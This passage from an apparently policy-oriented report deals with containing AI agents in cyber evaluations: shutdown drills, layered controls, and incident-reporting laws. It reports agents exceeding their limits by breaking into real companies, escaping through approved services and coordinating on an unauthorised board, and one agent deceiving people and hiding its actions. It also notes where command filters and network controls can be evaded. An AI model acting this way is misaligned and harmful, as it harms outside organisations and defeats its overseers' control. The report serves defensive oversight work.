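**Incident planning.** Before the trial, the company should list a security contact for every outside organisation whose systems appear in the copy, and for the supplier, which can cut off the model. OpenAI's email to a public mailbox shows why it is better to do this in advance.

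ASD's last key action is to fix vulnerabilities and use the lessons from incidents and evaluations in later tests. Any weakness the agent finds in the copied network probably exists in the live one too, so the transcript could show an attacker how to break into the company. Staff need to restrict access to the transcript, find out whether the supplier keeps a copy of it, and fix the worst problems by the end of the week.

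### Why prompts and model safeguards are not enough

ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance covers tests in which someone has deliberately weakened those safeguards, so evaluators cannot count on them for protection.

ASD and its partners wrote in May that agents may bypass instructions to achieve their objectives, and may behave differently during evaluations. Good behaviour in a short trial run is therefore only limited evidence that an agent will behave well in a longer one. Anthropic's simulated tests also suggest that model training doesn't yet reliably prevent misbehaviour.

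Hidden instructions in something the agent reads can also mislead it (prompt injection). iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that ASD recommends controls in the harness instead. The risk applies even in a sealed copy of a company's network, because the copy may include old phishing emails.

The word "solely" is important, because good prompts still help. The May guidance recommends giving agents explicit rules about what not to do, and such rules tell a monitor what counts as a violation. But for every limit in the prompt, a leader should ask what would happen if the agent ignored it. The freight company could answer as follows:

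| Limit in the prompt | Control that works if the agent ignores it |
| --- | --- |
| Attack only the copied servers | The environment has no route to other systems |
| Do not use real customer data | Staff have replaced it with invented records |
| Stop at 6 p.m. | The agent's keys expire at 6 p.m. |
| Do not alter the logs | The logs go to a machine where the agent cannot write |

After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to use overlapping layers of control. If one of the controls in the table fails, the prompt may still prevent harm, but the company should also have a way to stop the run.

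### Rehearsing the shutdown

ASD tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test. Stopping the agent's program doesn't remove anything it has already set up, such as a scheduled job on one of the copied servers, but isolating the environment keeps that job from reaching anything outside it.

Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that the UK's NCSC gave similar advice in August. Stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may also need to cut network access and the links between agents and the computers running their models. The freight company's supplier controls those computers, so it has to take part in the rehearsal.

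The commentator Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests running such a rehearsal by giving an agent harmless simulated changes to make and withdrawing its permission halfway through, while some actions are still queued. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, any delegated tasks ended, and the logs recorded it all. A status screen showing that the agent has stopped is not sufficient evidence.

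Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* adds that the drill should include agents working as a team. OpenAI's July test supports this, since METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. The article also says organisations should be sure that agents will obey an order to stop. Obedience is useful, but a shutdown that depends on it can fail in the same way as a prompt, because the agent may not comply.

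The freight company could run this drill before the trial:

1. A script inside the environment tries to contact a dummy server every second and queues a harmless job for ten minutes later.
2. Without warning, a manager tells the person on duty to stop the test.
3. That person cuts the network and the link to the model, revokes the keys and pauses the machines.
4. A colleague checks the dummy server's log for the last contact, tries the revoked keys, and confirms that the queued job did not run.
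5. The team checks that the transcript and machine records survived.
6. The team repeats the drill with several agents running harmless tasks.

The company should measure the time from the shutdown order to the agent's last successful action. If an agent issues a command every five seconds, a ten-minute shutdown allows another 120 commands. The team also needs to test each method of cutting off access separately. If it applies them all at once, a working network block could hide that the old keys are still valid.

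At least one drill should take place outside office hours, because a drill on a weekday morning would be a poor test of how quickly staff can respond on a Sunday. OpenAI's slow shutdown in July followed an alert on a Sunday, and UK AISI's agents went unnoticed from a Saturday to the following Tuesday, though neither organisation has blamed the weekend.

### What the leader has to decide

The technical team can propose answers to most questions about a test, but someone senior has to accept the remaining risk. The May guidance advises organisations to settle who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. For the freight company, the leader's decisions might look like this:

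| Decision | Reasonable answer |
| --- | --- |
| How much of the network does the trial need? | Five servers at first, then all 40 if the controls hold |
| Should the supplier reduce the model's safeguards? | No, because the company wants to know how the product performs as sold |
| What may the copy contain? | Real software and settings, but new passwords and invented customer records |
| Which outside connections are allowed? | Only the harness's link to the model |
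| When may the agent run? | Only while a trained person is on duty |
| Who may stop it? | The person on duty, without asking anyone |
| What stops it automatically? | An attempt to reach an outside address, or a monitor that stops working |
| When does the approval end? | After a week, or earlier if the model, harness or network changes |

The decision about safeguards is the easiest to get wrong. A government institute may need to know the most an attacker could do with a model, but a company choosing a security product usually doesn't. If the product's refusals interfere with legitimate testing, the company has learned something useful about the product.

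A supplier that runs the test itself needs a contract covering the same points. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists the usual terms for a security test, including targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, and notification if the tester comes across production data. It points out that these terms depend on the environment working as both sides believe it does. Before signing, the leader should ask for the result of the connection check and the times from the shutdown drill, and can postpone the trial if the team has done neither.

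### Which May advice applies only to deployment

The May guidance covers an agent's design, development, deployment and operation, and testing is a small part of it. ASD and its partners advise organisations to use sandboxes and attack the agent themselves before putting it into production, but give little advice on keeping the sandbox secure. The November guidance provides that advice.

Much of the remaining advice also applies to testing, including threat modelling, least privilege, short-lived credentials and independent monitoring. Some of this advice appears under deployment or operation, so an evaluator who reads only the development section would miss it.

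Other parts of the guidance make sense only for an agent doing real work. ASD and its partners recommend a phased rollout, in which the agent gains access and independence as the organisation learns to trust it. They also recommend that an agent keep partly working when some of its functions fail. That is useful in a customer service system but dangerous in a cyber evaluation, which should stop if its monitor or gateway fails.

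The May guidance's most important deployment rule is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If the trial goes well, the freight company may want to point the agent at its live servers. The November guidance would then no longer apply, and attacking the systems that run the business would hardly count as low-risk. A narrower job would fit the rule better, such as helping staff decide which of the weaknesses found in the copy to fix first. But ASD's July update urged organisations to adopt AI security tools at least as quickly as attackers do, so a company that follows both pieces of advice will have to balance caution against speed.

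## Who has adopted these practices and what the law requires

The US and Australian guidance is voluntary, so it protects outsiders only if companies adopt it. Some companies only state a policy, such as a promise to test in closed environments. Others describe a control in enough detail for a specialist to look for weaknesses. To verify that a control works, someone outside the company has to try to defeat it and report the result.

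OpenAI has come fairly close to verification. METR and Redwood tested its monitoring and found gaps, but they had not checked the repairs. Anthropic has published its terms for evaluators but has not explained how it will check that they comply. Google has told outsiders much less.

### Google's late confirmation of the Gemini incident

Google's Gemini broke into three real companies in May 2026 during a cyber evaluation by Irregular. Irregular had left the internet connection open by mistake, as it did in other clients' tests. One fictional target shared its name with a real company. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the other two break-ins began when the model searched the web for the company's name and found other companies' credentials. A closed network would have prevented all three break-ins, while a better name might have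 prevented only one. Gemini took no information, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. TechRadar puts the delay at about four months. Google failed to detect the incident for roughly the first two months, until Irregular told it in late July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*. For about seven more weeks, Google knew but chose not to tell the public. It informed the three companies, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities.

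Google defended its silence by saying that the break-ins did no damage and resembled a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay researchers to find flaws. The comparison is poor because these three companies had not invited anyone, whereas a company that runs a bug bounty programme invites researchers and sets the rules. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, objected that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

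Google also says Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real, so Google doesn't consider the behaviour misaligned. Stopping each time would be better conduct than some other models showed, but Gemini had already entered the systems by then. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

The public knows little about what has changed since. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process. Irregular said it had fixed the known issues on its side. Neither statement describes a control a specialist could assess. Google made its statement four weeks before the US agencies published their key practices, so it could not have cited them.

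### Other developers

Meta has promised a retrospective of its own incident. It would help readers judge containment if it covered which controls were in place, which one failed and how Meta tested the replacement.

All the disclosed incidents that TechRadar counts came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. This is not evidence that Microsoft, xAI or the leading Chinese developers contain their tests better. A company can know about a break-in for weeks without announcing it, as Google did, and a developer that never searches its transcripts may not know about one. The Kimi K3 episode doesn't show how well Moonshot AI contains its tests either, because Frontier Security set up that test.

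The system card, which reports a model's abilities, risks and test results, is a natural place for developers to describe their containment. For each cyber evaluation, a useful card would include whether the agent had internet access, who checked the connection from inside the sandbox, whether anyone monitored the runs live, and whether any run went out of scope. Readers would still have to rely on the developer's own account.

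### CrowdStrike's seven layers

The security company CrowdStrike uses agents to find software flaws and imitate attackers. *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the company contains these agents, in much more detail than Google has given about its own containment. CrowdStrike designed its containment on the assumption that an agent is capable and persistent, and that any single control may fail.

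| Layer | What it limits |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Network | A firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations |
| 2. Virtual machine | Each harness runs on a disposable machine of its own |
| 3. Container | The agent's programs can make only some requests to the operating system |
| 4. Process | The agent can touch only the files and network addresses it needs |
| 5. Tool calls | The agent can use only approved tools, with approved settings |
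| 6. Commands | A policy program allows, records, blocks or refers each command to a person |
| 7. Resources | Limits on time, spending and number of requests |

Some of these controls directly address failures from the summer. The agent never holds real passwords or keys, because a proxy outside its sandbox adds them to approved requests. The sixth layer blocks commands that publish software packages, upload code to remote sites or send messages. Rules like these would have made it much harder for Claude Mythos 5 to upload its harmful package, or for UK AISI's agents to act against people on GitHub.

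A person must approve other consequential steps, such as installing system software or loosening a container's restrictions. If nobody responds in time, the system refuses the request. The log records who approved what, which should discourage careless approvals. CrowdStrike also puts its rules in the prompt, but only so that agents don't waste time on forbidden actions.

CrowdStrike acknowledges several weaknesses. Its command filter looks for known patterns, so an unfamiliar command could get past it. The filters for commands and tool calls don't back each other up, so an agent that found a third way to act would avoid both, and the outer layers would have to contain it.

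However, the company is too confident about those outer layers. It says its network controls make it impossible to send data out, but they still allow traffic to approved destinations. OpenAI's agents escaped through this kind of approved service.

CrowdStrike says that none of its offensive agents has ever escaped. This is encouraging, but some layers may be inactive in a given experiment, and the company doesn't say which were active in the tests it counts. Its checklist describes the system as "independently testable" because it has an automated test suite, but CrowdStrike doesn't report that any outsider has run the suite. It also cites no government guidance. CrowdStrike sells security products for agents, and nobody outside the company appears to have verified the controls it describes.

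### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All developers of these models have to report certain incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, including publishing a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

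The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and on the texts of the laws:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
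| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

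Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) predicts that California's law will apply in practice to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A company that only tests other companies' models has no duties under any of the three laws. Irregular ran the faulty environment, but any legal duty to report the incidents would have fallen on its clients.

### Would a break-in at a stranger's website count?

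Suppose an agent in a cyber evaluation finds an open internet connection, breaks into a small company's website and reads some customer records. Nobody is hurt. The developer would have to report this only if it were a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in nearly identical words. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
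| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No, the agent did not touch any weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, the harm is far too small |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not on these facts |

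The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, but only where there is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in at a small company's website is the right type of event but far too small to qualify.

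An incident that causes no physical harm or vast property damage could be reportable only if the model deceived its developer. The agent in this example deceived nobody, because the connection was open. If it had falsified its logs to hide the break-in from its developer, the incident could be reportable, but only if the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but a hacking test is not usually designed to make the model deceive its developer.

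Who the agent deceives also matters. Read literally, the definition covers deception against the model's developer to subvert that developer's controls. In UK AISI's test, a Mythos 5 agent deceived strangers and tried to cover up what it had done, but AISI was running the test rather than the developer. An agent that deceives an outside evaluator may therefore not trigger the duty, even if its behaviour is very worrying.

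At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. If an attack by hundreds of agents on a company's production servers was not reportable, a single break-in at a small website almost certainly isn't. Snow's view doesn't bind a court, and he gave it before OpenAI had published its full technical report, but his office is the one that receives incident reports.

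Even when an incident is reportable, the victim might not be warned. The reporting sections of these laws require the developer to inform the state but not the website's owner, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may still apply, and the duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explicitly add to existing ones.

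A shorter deadline would help only if the law covered the incident. OpenAI took 30 days to report the Services Australia breach, twice as long as California allows. But the breach caused no known physical harm, so probably neither California's deadline nor a 72-hour one would have applied.

### Disclosure, with few required controls

Large developers must describe their approach to ten topics in their published frameworks, but none of the three laws requires a developer to close the network, monitor runs or build a kill switch. Two of the topics are closely related to containment: protecting unreleased weights, and managing catastrophic risk from a model's internal use, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 that the bill did not set particular standards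 and only required developers to explain their practices.

The frameworks can still create binding duties, because a large developer has to follow the one it publishes. If OpenAI put its rule on virtual machines in its framework, for example, breaking that rule could become a violation of state law. That risk gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the state's new office can also make rules, which might clarify how much detail is enough.

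The system card requirement has a similar gap. Before releasing a model, large developers have to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They could meet this requirement by naming an evaluator and reporting the scores, without describing the sandbox. The requirement doesn't apply when a developer gives an unreleased model to an evaluator, because that doesn't count as deploying it.

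Illinois adds the strongest check, an annual independent audit. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to assess whether a large developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency requirements. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

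This audit could verify containment only if the developer's framework covers it. If the framework requires a connection test before every run, the auditor can ask for the results, but a developer whose framework doesn't cover cyber evaluations could pass with an open network. The law also doesn't require the auditor to attack the sandbox. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may have no auditing experience.

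Federal guidance could also gain legal force by replacing state reporting rules. All three laws allow the state to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option would break state law if it ignored the federal document. The October key practices define a control incident broadly enough to include the website break-in, but reporting to NIST and NSA under them is voluntary, so a state could reasonably decide that they are not equivalent.

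### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Providers can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

The code sets different deadlines for different kinds of serious incident. For serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including cyberattacks, the first report is due within five days, even if nobody is injured. The website break-in could therefore be reportable in the EU if the breach counts as serious. A few exposed customer records might not be enough, but the case for reporting the Hugging Face attack would be much stronger than it was in California.

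Signatories to the code commit to security measures as well as disclosure. These measures mainly protect model weights from theft, including by the model itself. They are less useful for protecting third-party websites from an agent that isn't trying to steal its own weights.

### Britain's planned amendments

In October, Narayan announced amendments to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks and AI-powered attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they would include measures to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and to make sure serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed.

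A duty to report near misses could go further than any of the US state laws. Depending on the wording, an evaluator might have to report an open connection even if no agent had used it. As of October, the government had not settled many of the details, so it was unclear whether the website break-in would count. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, said the duty's success will depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". For cyber evaluations, the bill would need to cover evaluators as well as developers.

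Richard Wainwright of the identity-security company Okta wants kill switches to be considered for the bill. If the bill required them, they would be a containment control mandated by law, but the announced plan does not include them.

### US bills and Pentagon contracts

A US Senate bill would use military contracts to get more information from AI suppliers. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 29 September, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that the bill would cover companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

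The Senate bill would give suppliers 72 hours to report an acute national security risk. They would have seven days to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). They would also have to disclose past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

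The website break-in could well fall under the seven-day rule, because the agent acted outside its instructions. The supplier could still argue that the incident was not material. The 72-hour rule would probably apply only if the agent had reached something much more sensitive than a small company's records. The report would go to the Pentagon, so the website's owner might again not be told about the break-in.

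A separate House bill would cover some incidents that cause no physical harm. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. The bill might cover an agent that broke out of its sandbox but might not cover one that used a connection left open by mistake.

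Both bills focus on disclosure, although the Senate bill also calls for voluntary security guidance. An existing defence law could lead to more specific requirements. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that the law orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to include the framework's requirements in its contracts. The risks listed include contaminated training data, deliberate tampering and accidental data exposure. Most of these concern protecting the AI system, but the Pentagon could use the same contracts to require a closed network during cyber evaluations.

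### Formal standards

Formal standards bodies have worked on related subjects. The European body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025. Under these, developers must use dedicated environments for development and model tuning, keep them separate with technical controls, and limit access as much as possible. An evaluator could apply the same requirement to a cyber range, although it is mainly meant to protect AI systems from attackers.

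The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act, including one on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The international bodies ISO and IEC have a series on testing AI that includes a part on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). These projects could supply terms and methods for a containment standard. An auditor would also need requirements specific to cyber evaluations, such as a maximum time to stop a run and a connection test from inside the sandbox.
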